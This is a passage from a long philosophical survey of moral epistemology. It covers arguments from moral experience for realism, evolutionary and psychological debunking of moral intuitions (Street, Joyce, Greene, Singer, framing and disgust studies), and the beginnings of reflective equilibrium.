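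The example is not quite fair. You know how lotteries work, so you already have a defeater for your hunch, and a defender of Dancy's premise can agree that you should ignore the hunch. But knowing how lotteries work defeats the hunch because you can see no way tomorrow's number could have produced today's feeling. Someone who asks how a moral fact could have produced Clive's feeling is raising the same doubt, so Dancy's argument also eventually needs to explain how moral experience is connected with moral facts.

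### Whether people experience morality as objective

Each argument begins with an empirical claim about people in general, and Loeb complained that philosophers tend to support it from their own experience. He thought the evidence was mixed. People talk about moral feelings as well as moral beliefs, and they say that in ethics "it's all relative", or that what is right for a person depends on her own decisions. The fact that people state moral views in the same grammatical form as facts doesn't show much either. They also say that chocolate is better than vanilla, and may seem to taste that it is, but few think there is a fact about which flavour is better.

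The parallel with taste is a good objection to arguments from grammar, but a weaker one to Mandelbaum's argument, because people who prefer chocolate do not normally feel obliged to prefer it.

Psychologists have since asked people directly. In *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics*, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley (2008) gave American undergraduates statements about facts, morals, social conventions and tastes. The students said whether each statement was true, false or a matter of opinion. After learning that another participant disagreed with them, they said whether that person must be mistaken or whether perhaps neither of them was. On these measures, the students treated moral statements as nearly as objective as factual ones, and much more objective than conventions or tastes. But their answers differed greatly from one moral statement to another. They were far more likely to call it true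 that firing into a crowded street is wrong than to say there was a truth about early abortion. Almost all of them called early abortion a matter of opinion.

The students may also have imagined that the person disagreeing with them was another student. In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues varied who disagreed. One of their cases was a man who stabs a passer-by to test his new knife. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, the statement that at least one of two people who disagree about such an act must be wrong. They tended to agree with this statement when both people came from the participant's own culture. They agreed less when one came from an isolated warrior tribe, and tended to reject it when one was an extraterrestrial who cared mainly about increasing the number of pentagons in the universe.

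In *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2020), Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright thought the earlier questions were ambiguous. A student who says that abortion is a matter of opinion may only mean that people disagree about it or that the answer is hard to know. Pölzler and Wright explained the possible positions to their participants, checked that they had understood, and offered more answers, including that moral sentences are neither true nor false. Most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that the truth of a moral sentence depends on both their own moral beliefs and the dominant ones in their culture. In a later study with Lieuwe Zijlstra and Jacob Dijkstra, Pölzler asked about moral progress, knowledge and error. Most people did not treat these as objective either, nor did most of a separate sample of philosophers and philosophy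 students.

These results count against Brink's first premise, though perhaps less than they seem to. Lance Bush and David Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, argue that most participants in this research do not interpret the questions as the researchers intend. If they are right, the answers do not show whether ordinary people are realists. In addition, all of these studies measured opinions about morality, which can conflict with a person's experience. Somebody might sincerely tell a psychologist that morality is relative, then on the way home feel that she simply must help a child who has fallen off a bicycle, and Dancy could still appeal to that feeling.

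### What the conflict with desire rules out

Like Ana, Clive felt that he had to do one thing but, judging by what he did, most wanted to do another. Experiences like his are very good evidence against the simplest view, which is that an ought-judgement is just the person's strongest present desire.

Feeling obliged to act against one's desires is not necessarily good evidence for moral realism. Suppose there are three hypotheses, each with a probability of 1/3. The first is that there are objective moral facts and people can detect them. The second is that there are no such facts, and an ought-judgement is just the person's strongest desire. The third is that there are no such facts, and ought-judgements come from norms that people absorbed as children. Suppose also that the probability of sometimes feeling bound against one's strongest desire is 0.9 on the first and third hypotheses and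 0 on the second. The experience then rules out the second hypothesis and raises the probability of each of the others to 1/2. Realism gains probability only from the second hypothesis, which even Hume did not hold. Its odds relative to the third stay the same, because the experience is equally likely on both.

The figure of 0.9 is too high for realism alone. There could be moral facts that nobody ever felt or noticed, so realism predicts Clive's experience only if we add that people can detect such facts and that detecting them feels like this. This combination starts out less probable than realism alone, though realism's rivals also make additional assumptions.

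### Second thoughts, upbringing and projection

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) offers a more sophisticated theory of desire. Frankfurt described a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. The second desire is second-order because it is about another desire. Perhaps Clive likewise wants to save his melody but also wants to be a man who would be moved more by a woman's scream. This would explain why he feels divided, and why he is ashamed after doing what he most wanted to do.

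But it predicts other parts of the experience badly. The addict who resists his craving is likely to see his resistance as his own will, whereas the demand Clive feels seems to come from the woman's danger. People also feel bound by demands they would rather not feel. A man may wish he could stop feeling obliged to visit his cruel father, and still think he ought to go. His second-order desire is to be free of that motive, so it cannot be what makes him feel obliged. Frankfurt did not offer his theory as an account of moral obligation, and said that second-order desires need not reflect a moral stance.

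Upbringing predicts the experience much better. Hampton called such explanations psycho-social, and gave dressage as an example, a sport in which riders must present their horses with braided manes. To explain why riders feel bound by this rule, we would describe the social forces that produced it and how certain people respond to them. We could explain a moral norm the same way. Adults scold a child for hitting until she restrains herself without being scolded. The demand then seems to come from outside because it once did, and it opposes her desires because the adults were teaching her to resist them.

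Hampton thought this account fits moral experience less well than realism does. Riders know that braiding is a custom, whereas a moral demand seems to hold regardless of anyone's society or psychology. But people who have absorbed a norm may not remember where they got it, and, as Sidgwick noticed, even rules of politeness can seem self-evident.

The hardest cases for this explanation are people who feel bound to oppose what they learned, such as an abolitionist who grew up among slave owners. He may plausibly have applied a general norm against cruelty to people whom his neighbours had excluded from it. But if the explanation can account for his opposition and his neighbours' acceptance of slavery equally easily, it did not strongly predict either.

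Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is a problem for the view that feeling obliged against one's desires is evidence of objective value. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, but he believes he is doing wrong and suffers from his conscience. He feels obliged to turn in his friend, and this feeling opposes what he wants in much the same way as Clive's does. Yet there is no fact that Huck ought to return Jim to slavery, so his upbringing has to explain the feeling. A realist can rightly reply that hallucinations don't stop sight from being evidence. But we know a good deal about how hallucinating differs from seeing, and the realist needs a comparable account of how Huck's experience differs from Clive's.

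J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, agreed with realists about what moral experience is like. In *Ethics* (1977) he wrote that objective values would have "to-be-pursuedness" built into them, and he thought that ordinary moral judgements include a claim to objectivity. He accepted that his theory needed strong support because it conflicts with common sense. But he thought people objectify their attitudes, just as we may think of foulness as a quality of a fungus that disgusts us. People have a further motive to do this in morality, because they need to regulate one another's behaviour, and a demand that seems to come from the nature of things has more authority than "I don't want you to do that".

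Mackie meant his explanation to account for the feature that realists emphasise, so it predicts that feature well. It also appeals to a tendency we see outside morality, as with the fungus, and it combines easily with the explanation from upbringing. Children learn norms from other people, attach strong feelings to them, and then experience those feelings as qualities of acts. On this account we should expect Clive's experience about as strongly as realists do, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Evolutionary explanations may bring it even closer to 1, though whether such explanations also undermine the beliefs they explain is a separate question.

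### Whether expressivism can explain the demand without calling it an error

Mackie had to say that the experience misleads people. Horgan and Timmons hope to avoid this with a theory they call cognitivist expressivism. On their account, an ordinary belief is an "is-commitment", a commitment to things being a certain way. When Clive believes that the woman is in danger, he has an is-commitment to her being in danger. A moral judgement is a different kind of commitment, an "ought-commitment", to the same sort of content. When he judges that he ought to help her, he has an ought-commitment to his helping her. He need not also represent a further fact, that he ought to help.

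They then compare how the two commitments arise. Clive would rather not believe that the woman is in danger, but what he sees forces the belief on him. His judgement that he must help also comes from outside, is unavoidable and does not depend on what he wants. The main difference is that the judgement motivates him by itself, whereas the belief about her danger motivates him only together with a desire. They argue that the demand can therefore seem external and inescapable without seeming to be a moral fact. They conclude that introspection alone cannot show whether or not moral experience represents such facts.

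Some philosophers have tried to settle this indirectly, by asking what best explains the difference between two experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Preston Werner about two people who watch a gang set fire to a cat. One of them feels empathy in such cases and the other cannot. Werner argues that the best explanation of the difference between their experiences is that the first sees the wrongness of the act. Pekka Väyrynen replies that she may see only what her companion sees, then immediately judge the act wrong because of her training and moral beliefs. He thinks this explanation is simpler. Neither argument has clearly won, and the comparison can show at most what moral experience represents, which could still be false.

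William FitzPatrick answered Horgan and Timmons in 2022 with two cases. In the first, you have chosen to support a local café because you like it and its owners. The café cannot pay its rent this month, and you feel you must donate. You are moved by the café's need and may not think about your own desires at all. In the second, a car knocks a child off her bicycle and drives away, and you feel you must help her even though you will be late for a meeting. Both demands come from the facts in front of you, but they feel different. You know you could have chosen not to care about the café. In the child's case, the standard that requires you to help also seems binding, and you think anyone who rejected it would be making a mistake.

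FitzPatrick argues that Horgan and Timmons have explained only what the two cases share. On their theory, people hold their basic moral standards because of their psychology and upbringing, so the impression that these standards bind everyone regardless must be misleading. An expressivist might reply that part of our commitment is a readiness to call people mistaken when they don't share it. But people with the opposite standards could call us mistaken too, and we experience our standards as really being better than theirs.

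This seems a good objection to the claim that expressivism can take moral experience entirely at face value, but it does much less to show that the experience supports realism. A theory can predict an experience while implying that it is misleading. Someone who knows how arrowheads affect the eye expects the two Müller-Lyer lines to look unequal, even while knowing that they are equal. If people acquire standards from their upbringing without being aware of how, we should expect those standards to seem to them binding on everyone.

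FitzPatrick accepts that the bicycle case is also compatible with views other than realism. A Kantian might say that the standards come from the nature of rational will, and so bind everyone without being facts about the external world. FitzPatrick appeals to emotions to rule this out. He says that if you watch three teenagers humiliate and beat a smaller boy, you seem to encounter a value in the boy himself that they are violating. Kantians who trace the wrong to an inconsistency in the bullies' own wills do seem to misdescribe that experience. But Mackie would say that objectified anger and sympathy feel exactly like encountering such a value.

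### How we should settle moral conflicts

David Enoch's argument in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) relies less on how moral demands feel than on how people should treat one another when they disagree. Suppose we want to spend the afternoon together, but I want to see a film and you want to play tennis. We should toss a coin or take turns, and it would be wrong for me simply to insist. If we disagree about the shortest route somewhere, and I am right and have better evidence, I may stand my ground. Now suppose we have to test a new drug, and you want to test it cheaply on animals, but I think that causing them serious pain is wrong. It seems that I do not have to settle this by tossing a coin.

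Enoch uses such cases against the view that moral judgements merely report preferences.

1. When a conflict is due only to preferences, the parties should settle it impartially, and it is wrong for either to insist.
2. If moral judgements merely report preferences, moral conflicts are due only to preferences.
3. So, if moral judgements merely report preferences, it is wrong to insist in a moral conflict.
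4. But it is sometimes permissible to insist in a moral conflict.
5. So moral judgements do not merely report preferences.

In the *3:16 AM* interview "Shameless realism goes robust", Enoch says that this difference between conflicts captures much of what people mean by objectivity. The argument does not refute expressivists, who can reply that moral attitudes are special and should be treated differently from a taste for tennis. Enoch thinks this reply is ad hoc because expressivists have no further explanation of why moral attitudes are special, while a realist can say that moral conflicts are about what is true. But one explanation is that people need moral attitudes partly to settle clashes between their other preferences. Moral attitudes could hardly serve that purpose if we treated them as more preferences to be balanced.

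The main objection is to the first premise. Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, give examples of conflicting preferences that don't call for compromise. If you have two watches and I want both, you don't owe me one. If you want to eat Brussels sprouts and I want you to eat dog food, you don't have to eat a mixture of the two. In the tennis case, we both care most about spending the afternoon together, and perhaps that is why we should compromise.

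Manne and Sobel test this by making the moral case more like the preference case. Two people agree that saving a child matters most, and they can save her only if they act together. Each thinks a different method of rescue would be slightly better morally, though both methods are equally sure to work. If they have argued and still disagree, surely they should toss a coin, even though their disagreement is moral. Manne and Sobel also change the preference case. In the route case, I may insist because my belief is true and better justified than yours. Similarly, if my preference is well informed and reflects what I really want, and yours does not, I seem to have less reason to give yours equal weight.

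Enoch had already conceded that his principle has many exceptions, and *In defense of Taking Morality Seriously* (Enoch, 2014) replied to these and other criticisms. He thinks that a difference needs explaining even if it survives in only a small class of cases. It does, but the smaller the class, the more likely it is that another feature of those cases explains the difference, such as how much is at stake. People who aren't realists can also think that it matters much more whether an animal suffers than whether two friends play tennis.

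### Williams on reasons and motives

Enoch's realism implies that people can have reasons to act that do not depend on what they care about. Bernard Williams denied this in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could conclude that she should do it by deliberating soundly from motives she already has. His example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family has a military tradition and insists that he join the army, but he hates everything about military life and nothing he cares about would lead him to join. Williams thought Owen had no reason to join, however strongly his family felt that he did.

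On Williams's view, a person's reasons can differ from his present desires. Deliberation can correct mistakes, so a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink the liquid in front of him if it is really petrol. Williams also counted loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and dispositions to evaluate things among a person's motives. Clive's shame suggests that he cares about more than his symphony. If sound deliberation from everything he cares about would have led him to come down from the rock and help, then Williams's view also implies that he had a reason to help, even though he wanted to leave.

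Williams assumed that a reason must be able to explain why somebody acts on it, and he asked how it could do so unless the person already had some motive to start from. John McDowell replied that a man might come to see a reason because something changed him, as a better upbringing might have done, rather than by deliberating from what he already cared about. On that view, he could have had the reason before anything in him would have led him to recognise it. Williams would say that we can call a man who mistreats his wife cruel or brutal, but that we cannot truly say he has a reason to treat her better until he cares about something that would lead him to.

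To test Williams's claim against realism, we would need somebody like that husband, or a Clive who watched the attack and did not care about the woman at all. Realists think he would still have a reason to help her. But he would probably not feel any demand to help, so the experience that was supposed to support realism would be missing from the case where the two views disagree.

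## Whether the origins of moral intuitions undermine them

Ana's parents scolded her for taking things that weren't hers, as their own parents had scolded them. Long before that, people who stole from their neighbours may have left fewer descendants. Even if this fully explains why it seems to Ana that she ought to return the wallet, it doesn't follow that she may keep it. Most people believe that the earth goes round the sun because they were told so as children, and their belief is true.

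The origin of a belief can affect whether someone is justified in holding it. Richard Joyce, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. If you learned that your belief about the battle came entirely from such a pill, you should stop relying on it until you had checked it, even though Napoleon did lose.

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief's causes give no reason to think it true. It has a causal premise and an epistemic premise.

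1. A person holds a belief mainly because of a certain process.
2. That process would have been just as likely to produce the belief if it were false.
3. So, unless she has other grounds for the belief, she is not justified in holding it.

In terms of probability, the debunker claims that the likelihood ratio is 1, not 2 as in Ana's example. If acts of a certain kind would seem wrong to her with probability 0.8 whether or not they were wrong, her intuition does not change the odds that they are wrong.

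Debunkers have different targets. Sharon Street, an American philosopher, uses evolution to argue against moral realism. Joyce uses it to argue that nobody has moral knowledge. Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene want to discredit only some intuitions, mainly those that conflict with utilitarianism.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) defines realism as the view that some truths about value are independent of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. Her causal premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on these attitudes. A creature that took danger as a reason to approach would soon die, and one that thought it should attack its offspring would leave no descendants. People across cultures tend to think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers,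 that they should repay kindness, and that deliberate harm is a reason to shun or punish the person responsible. Selection would favour all of these beliefs, and we do not find whole societies that believe the opposite.

Street thinks that people inherit basic tendencies to feel that something is "called for", rather than moral judgements themselves. On her account these tendencies, which chimpanzees may share, influence what people judge on reflection. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they had to kill another man's infants, and women might not hold it against them. Human morality would then probably look very different.

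Street admits that her evolutionary story is speculative, and some of the evidence cited for inborn moral tendencies has weakened. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes a 2007 experiment in which babies watched a puppet try to climb a hill. The babies preferred to reach for a puppet that had helped it up rather than one that had pushed it down. When 37 laboratories later repeated the experiment with more than 500 babies, only 49% of those who saw this kind of show chose the helper, about what chance would produce. But Street's argument requires only that selection influenced the general content of human values, which is hard to deny in the case of caring for one's children.

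Realists must then decide whether selection has any relation to the moral truths they believe in. If it has none, Street argues, forming moral beliefs under its influence is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. You might arrive, but only by luck. So many moral outlooks are possible that it would be an astonishing coincidence if selection had given us one that was mostly true. Realists who deny any relation should therefore conclude that most of our moral beliefs are probably false.

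A realist might reply that people can correct for the influence of natural selection by reflecting on their values. They have done this for thousands of years and rejected many of those values. Street agrees that reflection has changed people's values greatly, but she points out that we always assess some moral judgements using others. If selection distorted the judgements we started with, it also distorted the ones we use to correct them.

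If realists instead say there is a relation, Street thinks it would have to be that our ancestors survived better because they could recognise moral truths. She calls this the tracking account and compares it with her adaptive link account. On that second account, the judgement that we should return favours spread because it made our ancestors return them, much as a reflex makes a hand withdraw from a hot surface, and it made no difference whether the judgement was true.

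Street gives three reasons to prefer the adaptive link account. It is simpler because it does not mention moral truths. It is also clearer. A creature that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but it is hard to say what would happen to a creature that failed to notice an independent moral truth. Finally, the adaptive link account explains more. People everywhere tend to favour their own group over outsiders, and selection could easily produce this tendency whether or not outsiders matter less. Realists who think that outsiders matter just as much cannot explain the tendency by saying that it is correct.

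Street thinks it is far-fetched to conclude that our moral beliefs are mostly false. She thinks we should give up realism to avoid that conclusion. If moral truth depends on our attitudes, as constructivists think, then it is no coincidence that evolved attitudes often match it.

### Whether realists can explain the match

Some realists defend tracking. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to a tracking relation are all flawed. Tracking is most plausible for naturalists, who think that moral facts are natural facts of some kind. If wrongness were the same thing as damaging cooperation, for example, our ancestors could have gained by noticing it, as they gained by noticing fires. Street replies that this only moves the problem, because someone has to judge that wrongness is the same thing as damaging cooperation and not, say, weakening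 one's tribe, and selection influenced that judgement too.

Other realists accept that selection never responded to moral truths but deny that our moral beliefs match those truths by coincidence. They give third-factor explanations, in which some further fact connects the beliefs with the truths. Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured creatures that pursue what helps them survive, and so favoured the belief that such things are good. If survival is good, many of these beliefs are true, although none of our ancestors ever detected a moral fact. In 2010, Erik Wielenberg appealed to our mental capacities instead. He assumes that any being with a certain ability to reason has rights. Believing that one has rights requires that ability, so anyone who has the belief is correct.

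Critics object that these explanations assume moral claims of the kind in question. The realist can give the usual reply to Cummins, that we cannot check eyesight without using it either. This reply has some force, but a third-factor explanation is too easy to construct. Among people who had evolved more like lions, men could assume that it is good to kill a rival's offspring, note that selection favoured men who believed this, and conclude that selection had led them to the truth. A third-factor explanation shows that a realist's beliefs about morality and evolution fit together. It may also show that someone already justified in thinking survival good need not give up that belief on learning about evolution. But it gives no independent reason to think that our moral outlook is more accurate than that of the lion-like people.

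Another reply is that Street's argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a seminar handout, sets out a common version. Evolution influenced our judgements about what we have reason to believe as well as what we have reason to do, so if the argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. But it would be strange if our attitudes determined whether fossils are evidence of extinct animals. Street accepted this consequence in 2009 and argued that reasons for belief depend on our attitudes too. People who find that incredible can reasonably take it as evidence that her argument contains a mistake, although it does not show them where. One difference between the two cases helps her, since a false conclusion about where the lions are can get someone eaten because it is false, and nobody has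 described a similar way in which people are harmed by the falsity of their conclusions about what is right.

Joyce argues that evolution explains our moral beliefs without appealing to independent moral facts, so we have no reason to think those beliefs true. This leaves open whether such facts exist, but he concludes that we should suspend judgement on whether anything is right or wrong, including whether Ana may keep the wallet.

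Katia Vavova argues that debunkers of this kind need some idea of what is morally true to show that selection probably led us astray. If we may assume that pain is bad and that children deserve care, selection seems to have given us fairly accurate moral beliefs. Without any moral assumptions, we can't tell how accurate they are. This is a good reply to the claim that our moral beliefs are probably false. It is less effective against Joyce, because you needn't know who won at Waterloo to see that you should not trust the pill. But you could give up your belief about Waterloo and then recover it from a history book, whereas Joyce offers no such source for morality. His epistemic premise therefore amounts to a requirement that moral beliefs have support from outside morality, which not everyone will accept.

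### Greene and Singer on the trolley cases

A debunker who rejects only some intuitions can rely on the rest. In 2001, Greene and colleagues scanned participants' brains while the participants read moral dilemmas, in two experiments with nine people each. Some dilemmas were "personal", like pushing the man off the footbridge, and others were "impersonal", like turning the trolley with a switch. The personal ones produced more activity in brain areas that the team associated with emotion, and less in areas associated with working memory. Participants took longer to answer when they approved of a personal harm than when they condemned it. Greene's team interpreted the delay as a sign that participants had to overcome an emotional reaction before approving.

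Singer built an argument on these results in 2005. For most of human history, people could kill one another only at close range, with their hands or simple weapons, so we evolved a strong aversion to that kind of violence but not to killing someone by flipping a railway switch. Singer thought it made no moral difference whether a method of killing was available to our ancestors, and concluded that we should disregard the intuition against pushing the man and decide by the number of deaths.

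In 2009, Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the response-time data dilemma by dilemma and found that the difference in response times came from a few dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly condemned the act, such as killing a boss because he is unpleasant. When they left these out, the difference disappeared. Greene accepted the criticism and pointed to a better experiment from 2008, in which 82 students judged dilemmas while also watching a stream of digits for a particular number. The extra task slowed them by about three-quarters of a second when they approved of sacrificing one person to save more, but did not slow them when they disapproved. However, the task didn't change how often they approved, so the experiment is only modest evidence about what produces the verdicts.

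Even a perfect experiment would establish only the causal premise. Selim Berker pointed out in 2009 that the epistemic premise, that physical closeness is morally irrelevant, comes from a moral intuition and not from brain scans. Most people share this intuition, so Singer can use it. But the causal premise has to be about the same feature, and *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (May 2019) argues that it isn't. According to May, people object less to pushing as such than to pushing someone deliberately or as a means to an end. Using force on a person as a means is much less obviously irrelevant to morality. Utilitarians will say it is irrelevant, but their opponents deny this.

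### Order and wording

The order in which someone hears two cases is more plausibly an irrelevant influence on their verdicts. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of dilemmas in different orders to 324 philosophers and two groups of non-philosophers. The order influenced the philosophers' verdicts about as much as the non-philosophers'. It also seemed to influence the philosophers' principles. Of those who first read about killing as a side effect, 62% later said that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect. Of those who first read about killing as a means, 46% said so.

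Three years later, the same researchers tried to eliminate the effect. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* reports on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with other graduate degrees, who rated acts from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Turning the trolley was rated 3.2 on average when it came first but 4.2 when it followed a case in which someone pushes or drops a person in front of the trolley, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. The average rating for pushing changed little, from 5.5 to 5.2. People who read about the switch first gave both acts the same rating 24% of the time, compared with 45% for those who read about pushing first.

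The researchers made half the participants wait before answering and told them to consider other versions of the case. Neither this nor familiarity with the trolley problem reduced the effect of order. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally in one order and 56% in the other. However, Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not replicate the earlier effect on principles. The share of philosophers who said that killing as a means is worse was 59% in one order and 62% in the other.

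If the participants were only learning from the cases, the order should not have affected how they compared them, because everyone who received the same pair had read both cases by the end. They may still have learned something, since reading about the footbridge first might make a person notice that the bystander at the switch also kills somebody.

Participants in the study also chose between two programmes for dealing with a disaster. One would certainly save some of the victims, and the other might save everyone or no one. Among the philosophers, 79% preferred the gamble when the description gave the number who would die, but only 32% did when an equivalent description gave the number who would be saved. The figures for the other participants were 83% and 43%. One suggestion is that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make their choices reasonable. Schwitzgebel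 and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same influence when it came second, and it did not.

Later research on ethicists is slightly more encouraging. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, describes how Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann used moral scenarios to test for five known biases. In one scenario, a man can save five swimmers by luring a shark towards a fisherman. The researchers found that expert ethicists were subject to some of the biases, but in some cases a little less so than laypeople.

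How much this matters depends on how often a change of order or wording would change a person's verdict. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) estimated this from existing studies. In one, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Of the participants who read first about a buyer who is a stranger, 88% later rated the lie as worse if the buyer is a friend, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. The difference is 22 percentage points, so she estimated that 78% would have given the same answer in either order. Across the studies that found an effect, this figure averaged 80%. She left out questions about what to choose, such as the one about the two programmes, because she thought they did not measure moral beliefs.

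The estimate is probably too favourable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, object that researchers cannot measure the extent of framing effects by comparing different groups of people. Suppose 70% of one group approve of an act, and 50% of another group approve of it after reading a different wording. The wording changes 20% of the verdicts if everyone it affects moves in the same direction, but it could change as many as 80% if some people move one way and some the other. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, adds that wording may change how strongly people hold a view without changing the view.

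In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) argue that May underestimates framing effects, and that even effects of the size he accepts would be a problem for moral beliefs. In a later meta-analysis, McDonald and others (2021) combined 146 experiments on the effect of describing outcomes as gains or losses. The average effect on moral judgements was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

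An ordinary intuition is still some evidence despite effects of this size. Suppose that irrelevant wording decides a fifth of Ana's verdicts, as if by tossing a coin. Wrong acts will then seem wrong to her with probability 0.74 instead of 0.8, and other acts with probability 0.42 instead of 0.4. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to about 1.76, and the probability that an act is wrong if it seems so to her falls from 67% to 64%. These effects matter more for anyone who relies on small differences between unusual cases, such as the difference between pushing the man and turning the trolley, which philosophers have used to support the principle about means.

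### Disgust

For a while, disgust seemed to be the influence that cast the most doubt on moral intuitions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people judged bad behaviour more harshly when they sat at a dirty desk or had just drunk something bitter. If a bad smell can make an act seem wrong, then the fact that it seems wrong is poor evidence that it is wrong.

But the effect is tiny, if it exists. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies in which researchers induced disgust unrelated to the act being judged. On average, the disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, but the estimate fell to −0.01 after they corrected for publication bias. Eleven laboratories later repeated the bitter-drink experiment with more than 1,100 participants and found no effect.

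This does not rule out that disgust at the act itself distorts moral judgement. A person may condemn gay couples because the thought of them disgusts him, whether or not he is sitting at a dirty desk. But people may also feel disgust at a corrupt politician because they have understood what he did. To debunk a judgement that rests on disgust at the act itself, we would have to show that the disgust is a response to something irrelevant.

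### Wide claims and strong evidence

May thinks these failures have a common cause. A debunker must show that the beliefs depend mainly on some influence, and that this influence clearly has nothing to do with right and wrong. May argues that it is hard to show both for a large share of our moral beliefs. The smell of a room is clearly irrelevant, but it has almost no effect on our moral judgments. They depend heavily on whether somebody intended harm, which is clearly relevant.

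May makes the same argument about evolution. Reproductive success is morally irrelevant, but people condemn theft because they care about fairness and harm, not because it reduces the number of their grandchildren. This answers a debunker who thinks people are secretly pursuing reproductive success, but Joyce can ask why we should trust the concern for fairness if it exists only because it once helped people reproduce. May replies that a debunker who refuses to rely on any values cannot defend his own claim about what is morally irrelevant. Like Vavova's argument, this reply has more force against the claim that our values mislead us than against the claim that we have no reason to trust them. May also sets aside whether moral truths are objective, so he does not try to answer Street.

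May's point is most useful for narrower arguments, which he thinks can succeed. Suppose most people object to harming pets but not to factory farming mainly because pets are cute. Hardly anyone thinks that cuteness determines how much an animal's suffering matters, so these people would have to find a better reason for the distinction or give it up. Similarly, research might show that people deny any duty to help refugees mainly because the refugees are far away. We know what evidence would support these conclusions, but May doubts that we have it yet for either one in a large group of people.

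### Intuitions that go against one's own interest

Slave owners' profits were a reason to distrust their approval of slavery. Similarly, someone who finds a wallet and decides that finders are keepers stands to gain 200 dollars, which is a reason to distrust his judgement. Ana's judgement would cost her the money, so this reason doesn't apply to her. If we know nothing else about the two of them, her judgement is better evidence than his.

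Arridge (2025) notes in *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology* that people who have made heroic sacrifices often believe they were morally required to make them, although most of us think such acts are optional. Arridge argues that philosophers should give special weight to what very good people tell them, because people's intuitions are only as reliable as the people are virtuous. Some heroes may say they were required to act out of modesty, but self-interest is an unlikely explanation for a belief that demands such sacrifices.

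However, natural selection does not always favour what is good for the individual. An inherited tendency to help relatives can spread if

r × b > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative, both in expected offspring, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is 1/2, so the tendency can spread if the benefit is more than twice the cost, even when the helper dies. Biologists call this kin selection. Help for people outside the family can spread by reciprocal altruism, in which those who give help are more likely to receive it later. Street uses both theories to explain why people feel bound to help their families and return favours. A person who feels such an obligation may really be acting against her own interest, and selection could still have produced the feeling.

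Neither theory fits the wallet case perfectly, because the owner is a stranger who may never learn who found it. But a reputation for honesty is valuable, and people are not very good at telling when no one is watching. So a general aversion to theft may have served our ancestors better than a habit of stealing whenever it seemed safe.

Culture can also shape moral intuitions. A group whose members keep their word and leave one another's property alone may prosper, and other groups may then copy its norms. Within such a group, people punish thieves, and parents teach children to feel guilty about stealing. In 2010, Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported experiments in 15 societies in which people divided money with an anonymous person. People divided it more equally in societies that bought more of their food in markets. We would expect this if norms of fairness towards strangers spread because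 they make trade possible, but the correlation could have other causes.

The people who benefit from a norm may also be a small, powerful group. Huckleberry Finn's conscience goes against his own wishes but benefits slave owners. So besides asking whether an intuition benefits the person who has it, we should ask who taught it to her and what they gained.

The intuitions that remain are those that seem to benefit neither their holder nor her relatives, her group or her teachers. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued in 2012 that one of these is Sidgwick's axiom that the good of any one person matters no more, from the point of view of the universe, than the good of any other. Natural selection should have worked against this belief, since somebody who acted on it would give as much to strangers as to her own children. They concluded that we accept it because we can see by reasoning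 that it is true.

But a belief can arise without selection favouring it, for example if people who already care about a few others notice that they have no good reason to stop there. That might be insight or only a habit of generalising. Guy Kahane pointed out in 2011 that utilitarians also need beliefs about what is good for people. Under the axiom, Ana must count a stranger's pain equally with her own, but the axiom doesn't imply that pain is bad. She would almost certainly have come to believe this through selection.

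## Reflective equilibrium step by step

Intuitions often conflict, and some are better evidence than others, so a person who relies on them needs a way to combine them. In reflective equilibrium, she does this by adjusting her judgements and principles until they support one another. According to Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and more philosophers use it than explicitly endorse it. Anyone who tests a principle against examples, and then changes her mind about either, is probably using it.

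### From Goodman to Daniels

The method comes from the theory of induction. Nobody has found a non-circular proof that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman suggested in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that we do not need one. We justify a rule of inference by showing that it fits the inferences we accept, and we justify an inference by showing that it fits our rules. When the two conflict, we give up whichever we are more willing to lose.

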